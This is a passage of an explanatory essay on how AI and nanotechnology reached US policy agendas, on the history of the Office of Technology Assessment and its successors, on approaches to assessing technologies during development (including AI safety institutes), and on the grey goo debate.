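Ethics came up in 57 of the documents, nearly all of them, compared with 59 for innovation and 37 for geopolitics. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. The problem mentioned most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment together made up only about 16% of the mentions of problems.

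Officials also made little use of scandals. Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes had been in the news, but about 96% of the events cited in the documents concerned matters such as technical advances, adoption by industry and military rivalry. Experts appeared in 57 documents and the public in 46. Only 24 documents proposed public engagement as a policy, usually in vague terms, while plans to involve experts often specified institutions and timetables.

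When officials did discuss ethics, they often treated it as a way to get people to use AI. The Department of Commerce, for example, warned that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". Bond made much the same argument about nanotechnology in 2003.

Schiff explains the pattern partly with Kingdon's tests for solutions. Engineers can propose technical fixes for privacy or bias, and these fit American policy well enough. Inequality has no technical fix, and redistribution meets more resistance. Schiff also suggests that agencies narrow broad ethical aims to fit their usual work. A road safety agency, for example, can address the safety of self-driving cars but has no tools to reduce inequality.

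Schiff labelled all the passages himself, and another reader might have sorted some of them differently. Ethics came so far behind on several measures that such differences probably would not change the main finding. A more serious limit is that the documents come mostly from executive agencies, and members of Congress may have talked about AI quite differently.

### Does Congress follow the public?

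*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. It identified frames by searching for keywords and tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

The table shows how much Congress's tweets changed when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity usually varies. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if no link existed. Researchers often require a p-value below 0.05.

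| Frame | Congress's tweets in an average week | Extra tweets | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. The public also led Congress in a second model, which tested whether one week's tweets predicted those of the following two weeks. Schiff concludes that the public influenced how much attention Congress paid to AI, but only when people discussed AI generally or as a source of innovation. He had expected the public might have a special influence on ethics.

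The general finding is better supported than the contrast between frames. With so few congressional tweets, the gap between 13.1% for ethics and 20.2% for innovation could easily be due to chance. People who use the hashtag #AI are unlikely to represent the public, since many probably work in technology or sell it. The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics grew from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only to about 8%. Something other than the public's tweets must have caused most of the growth in Congress, perhaps academics and campaigners.

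News coverage might lead both groups. A rise of one standard deviation in *New York Times* articles on AI went with 13.1% more AI tweets from Congress, and a rise in Congress's tweets went with 8.5% more articles, so the influence may have run both ways. A separate analysis combined worldwide news coverage, Google searches and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Regulatory events on AI increased from 0.15 a month to one a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Coverage was unusually positive in that period, so alarming news does not seem to be necessary for regulation. The amount of coverage did not help to predict regulation once the analysis accounted for how often people searched for AI. The tests could not show whether public attention leads to regulation or whether both rise as AI improves.

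Kingdon's point about available solutions helps explain how fast governments react once they are paying attention. Italy acted against ChatGPT about 120 days after its release because the Italian data protection authority could use its existing powers. Governments that had to write new rules generally took longer.

### An experiment with state legislators

Policy entrepreneurs can try to get lawmakers' attention with facts or with stories. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested both on more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams,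 whom police had wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about the rivalry between the United States and China.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control email and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held for both parties.

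Both increases are relative to the control group, so the number of extra offices that engaged depends on how many control offices did. If 50 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, the figure would be 64 with expert information and 67 with stories. If only 10 had, both figures would be about 13. Low rates are common in this kind of research. When the same team emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators that December, 129 took part, or about 2%.

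Because the emails were randomly assigned to offices, the difference in engagement almost certainly came from the emails. A click shows that the message got some attention, which an advocate needs at minimum, but it may come from an assistant and take only a second. It does not show that a legislator read the material, changed their mind or supported a bill. The control email may also have offered a less interesting link, which would exaggerate the advantage of both facts and stories.

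Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, as were offices in well-resourced legislatures. The second finding is inconvenient for advocates, because legislatures with few staff probably need the information more.

### How AI became a partisan issue

Nanotechnology legislation passed through Congress with little party conflict, and AI looked similar at first. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how this changed in the states, using the survey of 129 legislators and the history of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

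In the survey, 65% of legislators preferred to start regulating AI straight away, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate it. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial algorithms is a good example of policy entrepreneurship. These algorithms help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft the bill because its members lose business when courts release people without bail. The first version required the tools to be free of bias. When opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, the sponsor, a Republican, shifted the argument to transparency. The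 legislature dropped the bias requirement, kept a rule that the tools be open to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a bill requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans opposed an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines. Civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and insurers opposed it. The next year, a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition in policing and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and groups that used the technology did not unite against it.

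Jacobson and colleagues conclude that partisanship depends on how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue falls under. They call the deliberate choice of a favourable policy area "subsystem shopping". Idaho's sponsor, for example, presented his bill as a matter of technology and constitutional rights, areas where the parties were less divided than on criminal justice. This adds to Kingdon's account, because the choice of a problem also affects which politicians will oppose the solution.

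The laws are better evidence of how far the parties agreed than the survey, because only about 2% of legislators answered it, and they may well have been unusually interested in AI. However, the researchers looked only at bills that became law, so they may have missed the worst party conflicts. Early agreement may also have been shallow, with some Republicans accepting light rules to prevent stricter ones and Democrats seeing the same rules as a first step.

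Much of the evidence on how AI first reached lawmakers' agendas comes from one research programme. Daniel Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), already contained the work on documents, tweets and emails, and he also co-wrote the study on partisanship. Nearly all the data come from before ChatGPT, when few voters had used a chatbot and AI companies were only beginning to lobby in the states.

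### After the 2026 elections

By 2026 the politics of AI had changed greatly. In a voter poll reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 36% saw AI as a big threat, another 35% found it concerning, and 8% found it exciting. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (March 2026) reported that Democratic state lawmakers were sharing draft bills and notes on lobbying in a private group chat. Campaign groups that wanted lighter regulation were spending record sums against state candidates who wanted stricter rules.

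In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety rules had done well, and Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely.

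The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI already in use. That month, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

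Kingdon's account explains much of this. An election changed who controls Congress, the public mood had turned against AI, and advocates had a bill ready. Casar's move to a narrower ban also resembles the way specialists trim proposals that seem unworkable or too extreme. But the superintelligence ban was mainly written to solve different problems from the ones candidates talked about. Its supporters could argue that a pause would protect jobs, but it would be harder to present a ban on future systems as a remedy for the chatbots children use now. Bills on children's safety or electricity prices fit voters' complaints more closely, so on Kingdon's account they should advance more easily.

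The account is weaker on timing and on what happens once an issue is on the agenda. AI has had lawmakers' attention for several years, much longer than the idea of a brief window suggests. Whether a bill passes also depends on how much opposition it faces. The nanotechnology law gave money to researchers and required little of companies, so few people had reason to oppose it. A ban on building more capable AI would threaten the plans of some of the country's richest companies, and it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

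## How technologies are assessed while they are still being developed

Members of Congress voting on a ban on superintelligent AI will need to know which existing systems it would cover and what the country would give up. Most of the people who can tell them work for the companies the ban would affect. Congress had the same problem in the 1960s with rockets and nuclear reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees got their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it.

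Congress responded by creating its own office, whose staff studied technologies from outside and reported to lawmakers. Social scientists later tried to make assessment part of the research itself, so that scientists could act on the findings while the technology was still easy to change.

### An office that served Congress

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 set up the Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The office's budget grew from $2 million in the 1974 fiscal year to $21.3 million by 1995, when it had about 200 staff. It produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

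A study by the Office of Technology Assessment started with informal talks between the office and the staff of a congressional committee. The committee's chair then made a formal request, usually together with the senior member from the other party. According to *The Assessment Process*, the office's staff checked whether they had the resources for the study, whether they could provide useful information, and whether both parties wanted it. The director then sent a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, half from each party.

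For each major study, the office recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times. Panel members suggested other approaches and criticised drafts, but the office did not ask them to agree, because it wanted a wide range of views. The office kept responsibility for the conclusions, so a company on the panel could object to a finding but not veto it. Staff meanwhile collected data, visited sites, held workshops and hired contractors to write case studies. They then drafted the report, and colleagues and outside experts reviewed it. The process took one to two years.

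The last steps of an assessment could go quickly. The panel for a 1976 health study by the Office of Technology Assessment went through a nearly complete draft page by page on 31 March. Staff revised it, and the board approved its release on 13 April, subject to final editing. The draft then went to about 40 more people. A finished report normally went first to the committee that had asked for it, then in summary to every member of Congress, and then to the public. Staff then gave briefings and testified at hearings.

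The reports compared options for Congress without recommending any of them. Both parties could therefore use them, but the office's influence is hard to measure because a law can hardly be credited to a report that recommended nothing. Supporters in Congress who want the office back say that one study, on computer upgrades at the Social Security Administration, led to savings of over $350 million. That would have funded the office for about 16 years at its 1995 budget, but nobody knows how much the administration would have saved without the study.

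The office did less well at early warning, the task the Act put first. Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon (2005), in *The Future of Technology Assessment*, report that it largely gave up long-range foresight after members of Congress criticised it. Some members thought such studies had little practical use, and many conservatives distrusted them as a first step towards regulation. The office drifted towards technologies already in use or in dispute, where, in terms of Collingridge's dilemma, evidence was easier to find but change was harder.

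### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and wanted to shrink the government, beginning with Congress's own budget. Representative Ron Packard, who oversaw that budget in the House, admitted that the Office of Technology Assessment had done a good job but said that other bodies did the same work. He named the Congressional Research Service, which answers lawmakers' questions, and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO). The House voted to transfer the office's functions to the research service. A Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the final law ended the office's funding instead.

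Packard's argument has some merit because several bodies did study technology for Congress. But none combined a technical staff with a bipartisan board, and Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that the auditor employed mainly accountants. Rodemeyer and colleagues found that Congress generally asked the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisers, for more studies after the office closed, but the Congressional Research Service cites an analysis in which the increase soon faded. Academy reports also tend to recommend a course of action, and many legislators do not want recommendations.

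Critics had long complained that the reports came too late. A Congress lasts two years, so an 18-month study that began six months into a Congress would be ready just as that Congress ended. The office tried to make up for this with briefings, testimony and shorter papers, but it kept its reputation for slowness.

The accusation of bias did more political damage. In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, on using lasers and similar weapons in space to shoot down missiles. The paper was sceptical of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of trying to discredit the plan, and specialists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. The office's director asked three analysts to review it, and they advised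 him not to withdraw it, but Heritage said that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, but the office's defenders could not settle the dispute by showing that Carter's physics was right, because Heritage also doubted the motives of the people who chose the subject and the reviewers.

Rodemeyer and colleagues add that the office was weak partly because only committee chairs could request studies on their own authority, so ordinary members had little contact with it and few missed it. They also say that expert advice is most valuable when it raises questions politicians would rather avoid, but any office that depends on those politicians for funding has good reason not to raise them.

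The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995. Its staff put over 100,000 pages of its work on a set of CD-ROMs, *The OTA Legacy*.

### What European parliaments do differently

European parliaments began to set up similar offices in the 1980s. Most still exist, and they differ from the American office mainly in who carries out the assessments.

In France, members of parliament assess technologies themselves. A deputy or senator hears the witnesses and signs the report, so at least one politician is familiar with its contents. The German parliament contracts a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its assessment office, which puts some distance between the analysts and the parties. The British office is best known for four-page briefings that any member can use. This format responds to two problems with the American office, which was slow and served a narrow clientele.

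Denmark and the Netherlands went furthest from the American model. The Danish Board of Technology held consensus conferences, in which ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote the conclusions. The Dutch office, now the Rathenau Institute, has the task of stimulating public debate as well as informing parliament. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) call expert-led assessment "instrumental" and assessment with public deliberation "discursive".

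Richard Sclove, an advocate of public participation, criticized the American office's reports for giving a misleading impression of objectivity, since someone has to decide which effects matter before anyone can study them. The discursive approach partly addresses this criticism, because involving citizens at least makes that choice visible. But participation did not protect the Danish board politically, and the Danish government stopped funding it in the early 2010s. The board continued as an independent foundation.

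### The American successors

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law, without staff or money. The House voted to give it $6 million for 2020, but the final budget left this out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum for the 2026 fiscal year (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). A separate House bill to revive and rename the office had 51 co-sponsors when introduced in 2019, 31 the next time and 11 the time after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* does not list the office among the bodies in the House's 2027 spending bill.

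Much of the office's work has moved to the GAO, as Packard suggested. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019. GAO (2025) reported that the team had grown from 49 people to a projected 175, including 42 with doctorates. The old office had about 130 research staff, about 75 of them with doctorates if the 58% share suggested by its own account is right.

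GAO's assessments go through many of the same steps. Staff convene experts, often through the National Academies, hold workshops and send drafts to reviewers inside and outside the agency. The assessments also offer policy options. But no bipartisan board of legislators chooses the subjects or approves the reports, so fewer politicians have a reason to defend them. The team partly compensates with speed and reach. By March 2025 it had published 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and GAO counted over 90 technical consultations with Congress in 2024.

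In April 2026 the acting head of the GAO gave Congress a list of 44 assessments that the agency had finished or begun since 2019 (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Eight have artificial intelligence in the title, and three of those are on generative AI, which produces text and images. The list also includes brain-computer interfaces. That month the agency published a short foresight paper that covered neural implants for human augmentation, among other topics. Such augmentation had excited participants at the NBIC workshop a quarter of a century earlier.

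The GAO's best evidence of influence is its own claim, in *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology), that one assessment prompted a law on sustainable chemistry. This is more specific than most such claims. The law required a White House office to coordinate federal programmes in the field, which is close to what the assessment had recommended, though others had also been working for such a law.

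Funding is a more immediate problem. In June 2025 a House committee voted to cut the GAO's 2026 budget by 48%, as MeriTalk reported. The Senate resisted, and the agency ended up with $811.9 million, the same as the year before. But costs have risen, and Brown told senators that even with the increase it requested, the agency would have about 10% fewer staff in 2027 than at the end of fiscal 2024.

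Congress could also protect the team by writing it into law. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body created by Congress. It would authorise the team for ten years at $13.4 million a year, with a separate line in the GAO's budget and "complete research independence" for its staff. Any member of Congress could ask for the team's help, not only a committee chair. The team would have to scan for emerging technologies and tell every member, at the start of each Congress, which subjects it could analyse. Before the ten years ended, the head of the GAO and the team's director would each report on whether the team was still needed.

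This would fix two of the old office's weaknesses, its narrow clientele and its move away from foresight. The team's director could also begin some work without a request. But the draft does not provide for a bipartisan board, and $13.4 million is only 40% of the old office's 1995 budget in 2019 dollars. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was still looking for members of Congress to introduce the draft. A companion draft, the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a science and technology adviser to Congress as a single point of contact.

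### Moving assessment into the design process

A legislature's assessment office usually has to wait until a technology has become a political subject before assessing it. Guston and Sarewitz describe this division of labour as "science proposes, society disposes". Researchers decide what to build, and assessors then advise society on how to live with it. They trace the alternative, assessing a technology during its development, to a 1947 American government report, which suggested that "competent social scientists should work hand in hand with the natural scientists" so that some problems might never arise.

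Constructive technology assessment feeds the results of an assessment back into the design of the technology. Dutch researchers developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, largely with the support of the office that became the Rathenau Institute. It has three main tools. Assessors work with stakeholders to map the technology's recent development. They arrange early, small-scale trials to reveal unexpected effects. They also get designers talking to likely users, so that social effects become design criteria alongside cost and performance.

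Smart electricity meters show what can happen when a technology is not assessed during development. The Dutch government planned to make them compulsory, with readings as often as every quarter of an hour, which reveal when people are at home. In 2009 the Senate refused to make the meters compulsory, largely because of privacy, and the government had to let households decline them. In a trial of a few hundred homes, residents who were free to complain might well have raised the objection while engineers could still change how often the meters reported.

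Constructive TA works best when there is something to try out, but nanotechnology projects in 2002 often had only a research proposal. Guston and Sarewitz therefore suggested real-time technology assessment (real-time TA), in which social scientists work alongside the laboratory from the start of a project. Real-time TA uses opinion surveys, focus groups and scenarios instead of trials, and adds the study of past technologies. In 2004, the European CTEKS group called for a similar approach under the name "accompanying research".

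They did not think assessors could predict a technology's effects, and they compared the problem to hurricanes. Nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still save lives. For technology, they recommended small decisions, close monitoring and frequent correction. Collingridge's advice was very similar, but they wanted the correction to begin in the laboratory.

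### One example through the four parts

Zeolites are crystals of aluminium, silicon and oxygen with tiny pores. Chemists thought they could design the pores to trap particular pollutants. One early idea was to release zeolite crystals into dirty air, where they would float and clean it. Guston and Sarewitz use artificial cells to illustrate the first part of real-time technology assessment and zeolites for the later parts, but zeolites can illustrate all four.

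**Historical analogies.** Researchers look for earlier technologies that resemble the new one and study who responded to them, and how. For floating crystals, asbestos is an obvious case, but erionite is a closer one. Erionite is a natural zeolite that forms fibres, and it has caused a cancer of the lining of the lungs in several Turkish villages. Designed crystals need not be fibrous, so the analogy does not show that they would be dangerous, but it gives the chemists a reason to check whether the shape they have chosen resembles the shape that causes harm. The public accepted genetically modified organisms much more readily in medicine than in farming, so people might also react differently to crystals in a hospital's air filter and crystals in the open air.

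**Mapping of research.** Assessors map who is working on what by searching publications, counting who cites whom and interviewing scientists. They then ask those scientists to correct the map, and repeat the process as the field changes. A 1995 survey of nanotechnology publications found many kinds of researchers but little exchange between them. A map of zeolite research might show that the chemists who design pores never cite the toxicologists who study inhaled particles. A funder could then pay for a joint project while both groups were still at an early stage.

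**Communication and early warning.** Assessors follow media coverage and use surveys to learn what people hope for and fear, including emotional reactions that factual questions would miss. The crystals address one public worry, air pollution, but could create another because people would breathe them in. Guston and Sarewitz wanted to find such "showstoppers" before a product existed. A laboratory might use this information to change the product, or a company might use it to improve the advertising.

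**Assessment and choice.** The assessors and the laboratory's scientists write a first scenario, S, perhaps one in which cities release crystals on smoggy days. Scientists and members of the public then discuss it and produce alternatives, S′ and S″. In S′, the crystals might stay fixed in a filter on a factory chimney. Back at work, some of the scientists may decide to study how to bind crystals to a surface instead of how to keep them airborne. Everyone records, in diaries or interviews, what they have learned and decided. If the technology turns out more like S′ than S, the assessors count this as a result of the assessment.

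That last step can be used to test whether such discussions in real-time TA change what scientists choose to work on. The test is weak without a comparison, though. The laboratory might have given up on floating crystals anyway because they cost too much or could not be recovered. A stronger test would compare laboratories that had the discussions with similar ones that did not.

Guston and Sarewitz thought nanotechnology was already too large and varied for a single assessment, so they suggested starting with pilot projects. They also thought the public would be hard to interest in something so abstract, since people usually become concerned about a technology only after it is on sale. They therefore proposed choosing pilots that resembled existing controversies. They expected general acceptance to take decades, as it had for energy efficiency.

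### What happened when people tried it

The Human Genome Project was the first large test of social research inside a science programme. Its American funders set aside 3% of their budgets, and later about 5%, for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). This paid for a great deal of scholarship on genetic testing, privacy and discrimination. Guston and Sarewitz complained that such work was poorly integrated with both science policy and the scientific research itself.

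The criticism is fairer about the ELSI programme's influence on the laboratory than about its influence on the law. In 1995 a working group attached to the programme helped draw up recommendations against health insurers' use of genetic information, and in 2008 Congress passed a law forbidding insurers and employers to discriminate on that basis. Thirteen years is slow, and many other groups campaigned for the law. But legislators could prevent this harm without stopping the sequencing of the genome, so ELSI research done outside the laboratory could still be useful. It would have been much less useful if the experiments themselves had been dangerous.

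The 2003 nanotechnology law called for closer integration, and the National Science Foundation responded in 2005 by funding a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, directed by Guston. The centre received about $13 million up to 2016, or about $1.2 million a year, less than a quarter of what the original Senate bill would have given such a centre.

The centre used the four parts of real-time technology assessment as its research programme. It called its larger aim anticipatory governance, meaning building a society's capacity to handle new technologies through foresight, public engagement and joint work between social and natural scientists. Guston and Sarewitz had used the same phrase in 2002 for something they thought impossible, because technological change was too unpredictable. The centre's version no longer involved prediction.

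The centre was a productive research centre that trained students, surveyed public opinion and brought lay people together with nanotechnologists. It is much harder to find a nanotechnology product that changed because of its work. The centre aimed to build capacity, and the value of that may only become clear when a later technology arrives, which also makes failure difficult to detect.

Laboratory placements give more direct evidence. Erik Fisher spent about three years in the engineer Roop Mahajan's laboratory at the University of Colorado. He met researchers regularly and asked what they were deciding, what alternatives they had and who might be affected. Fisher reported that these conversations contributed to changes in experiments and safety practices, including the choice of a catalyst for growing carbon nanotubes. He then led a larger project from Arizona State in which ten doctoral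 students each worked in two laboratories.

The project showed that placements are practical. Scientists let the visitors in and often found their questions useful for their own work, which weakens the objection that social research must slow science down. It is less clear how often the visits changed anything, because the published accounts mostly describe single cases, and the visitors, who had reason to hope for an effect, usually wrote them. The changes were also ones that a researcher can make alone. A visiting doctoral student may persuade a chemist to try a safer catalyst, but neither decides whether a company will sell the product or an army will use it.

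### How AI is assessed in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared assessment of AI. Governments agreed to commission it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and over 100 experts contribute. The United Nations has since created its own 40-member scientific panel. Several governments also run institutes that test AI models, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

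| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Government testing institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the 2023 summit | UN General Assembly, 2025 | National governments |
| What it studies | Existing research on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts | Individual models, some before release |
| Who takes part | Independent experts, with advisers nominated by governments | Experts serving in a personal capacity | Technical staff, contractors and developers |
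| What it produces | Annual report, with shorter updates | Annual summary | Test results, some of them published |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | Mainly technical advice to developers and officials |
| Part for the lay public | None formally | None formally | None formally |

The first two use much the same methods as the old Office of Technology Assessment. They gather experts who disagree, have drafts widely reviewed and leave the choice of policy to politicians. The safety report's shorter updates also address the complaint about slowness, which is more serious for AI than for most subjects the office studied. But neither has a client with a decision to make. A committee chair who asked the office for a study often had a bill in mind, and the office could compare the options in it. A report written for every government cannot compare the options in a particular government's bill.

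The UN panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI. This may help the panel survive, given how the Office of Technology Assessment was harmed by its work on missile defence, but it leaves out some of the uses that governments have most reason to worry about.

In the United States, the GAO fills part of the gap. In February 2026 two Republican leaders on the House science committee asked it to review all federal and state laws on AI to inform future legislation (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Seek GAO Review of State and Federal AI Regulations*, 2026). That review would not assess the technology itself. For such assessments, the GAO depends on what companies will disclose, whereas the old office's board could subpoena documents. When the GAO studied the environmental effects of generative AI in 2025, it found that developers generally did not report details of their energy and water use.

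The testing institutes come closest to constructive TA. They test a model under controlled conditions, sometimes before the public can use it, and tell the developer what they find. If testers get a model to give instructions for making a dangerous virus, for example, the developer can add safeguards before release. The assessment directly affects the design, and it takes weeks instead of years.

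But the tests come late in development, when the developer has already chosen the training data, spent most of the money and often announced the product. The developer is therefore more likely to add a safeguard than to reconsider what it has built. The institutes also concentrate on dangerous abilities and security, and seldom ask whether people want a given product. Practitioners of constructive TA asked users that question at the start. The British and American institutes have mostly relied on agreements with developers for access, and the American one has no basis in statute. A Senate bill to provide one, first introduced in 2024, was reintroduced in February 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

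For AI, research mapping is the best developed of the four parts of real-time technology assessment, because universities and private groups track publications, computing power and investment in detail. Pollsters also measure public attitudes often, but developers can seldom learn from the results which design choices people object to. Speakers on AI often draw historical analogies, especially to nuclear weapons, but none of the three main assessments uses such analogies systematically.

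AI development mostly lacks joint work between laboratories and the public. Some AI companies employ researchers who study social effects and can raise concerns while a model is still in training. These researchers know the systems far better than Fisher could have known nanotube chemistry when he arrived in Colorado. But unlike Fisher, they work for companies that need to sell the technology being assessed.

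## Choosing which possible futures to assess

Assessors of a technology that hardly exists have to guess what it might become. In 2000, nanotechnology might have led to stronger plastics, toxic dust, soldiers with brain implants or tiny robots that consumed the biosphere, and no assessment office had the staff to study every possibility. Assessors may waste effort on developments that never happen or overlook some that do.

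The early debate on nanotechnology and converging technologies focused mostly on two futures, neither of which has arrived: machines that copy themselves without limit, and people with redesigned bodies and minds. At the time, factories were already making nanoparticles, and toxicologists knew little about their effects on the lungs.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build a copy of itself. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He later explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he had sketched a worst case because he feared people would be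 so taken with the benefits that they would ignore the dangers.

Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, checked the speed claimed in this warning. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, he calculated how much heat replicators would give off as they broke down living matter, which did not require building an assembler. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner.

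Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems whose *Wired* essay spread the fear of grey goo, had read Drexler in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him electronic circuits made from single molecules were practical. Joy (2000) concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. But molecular circuits do not build anything, so their success was weak evidence that assemblers were coming.

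Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines. Joy thought the shield might attack the biosphere, and saw "relinquishment", or giving up certain kinds of research, as the only realistic choice. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He admitted that inspectors would have a harder job with the new technologies, because companies were developing them for ordinary commercial uses.

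Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the danger was imaginary. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001) said that such robots would "never" appear. Smalley argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that there was no room for them (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off in the right place (the "sticky fingers" problem).

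The two men debated this in letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* two days before President Bush signed the nanotechnology law. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers and, like enzymes, would position whole molecules. Smalley answered that known enzymes work in water, and so cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler then said he meant something more like a factory, with conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes. In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one.

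Smalley's strongest point was that Drexler had not shown which reactions would work reliably, or that there were more than a few of them. But this fell well short of proving self-replication impossible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that both finger problems are objections to building with positioned molecules, not to self-replication, which bacteria already do. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the feasibility study that the 2003 law called for, the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing would achieve, and it recommended experiments.

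Both men had a stake in the debate. Smalley had promoted the national research programme and worried that scare stories would weaken public support for it. He had just read 30 essays on nanotechnology by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom thought self-replicating robots were possible. Drexler wanted a programme of his own, and argued that the dangers were a reason for the United States to develop the technology first.

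### The move to nanoparticles

By then attention was already shifting from self-replicating nanorobots to nanoparticles. Many participants at a British workshop thought such robots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some of the experts there were more concerned that carbon nanotubes and other nanoparticles might harm people's health in unpredictable ways.

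In June 2004 Drexler himself called grey goo "an obsolete distraction". He and a colleague had concluded that a desktop factory that could not copy itself would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to build a runaway replicator. This argument applies better to accidents than to malice, and Drexler now thought the main danger was what people might choose to do with the technology. He also regretted the name, which he thought was too catchy.

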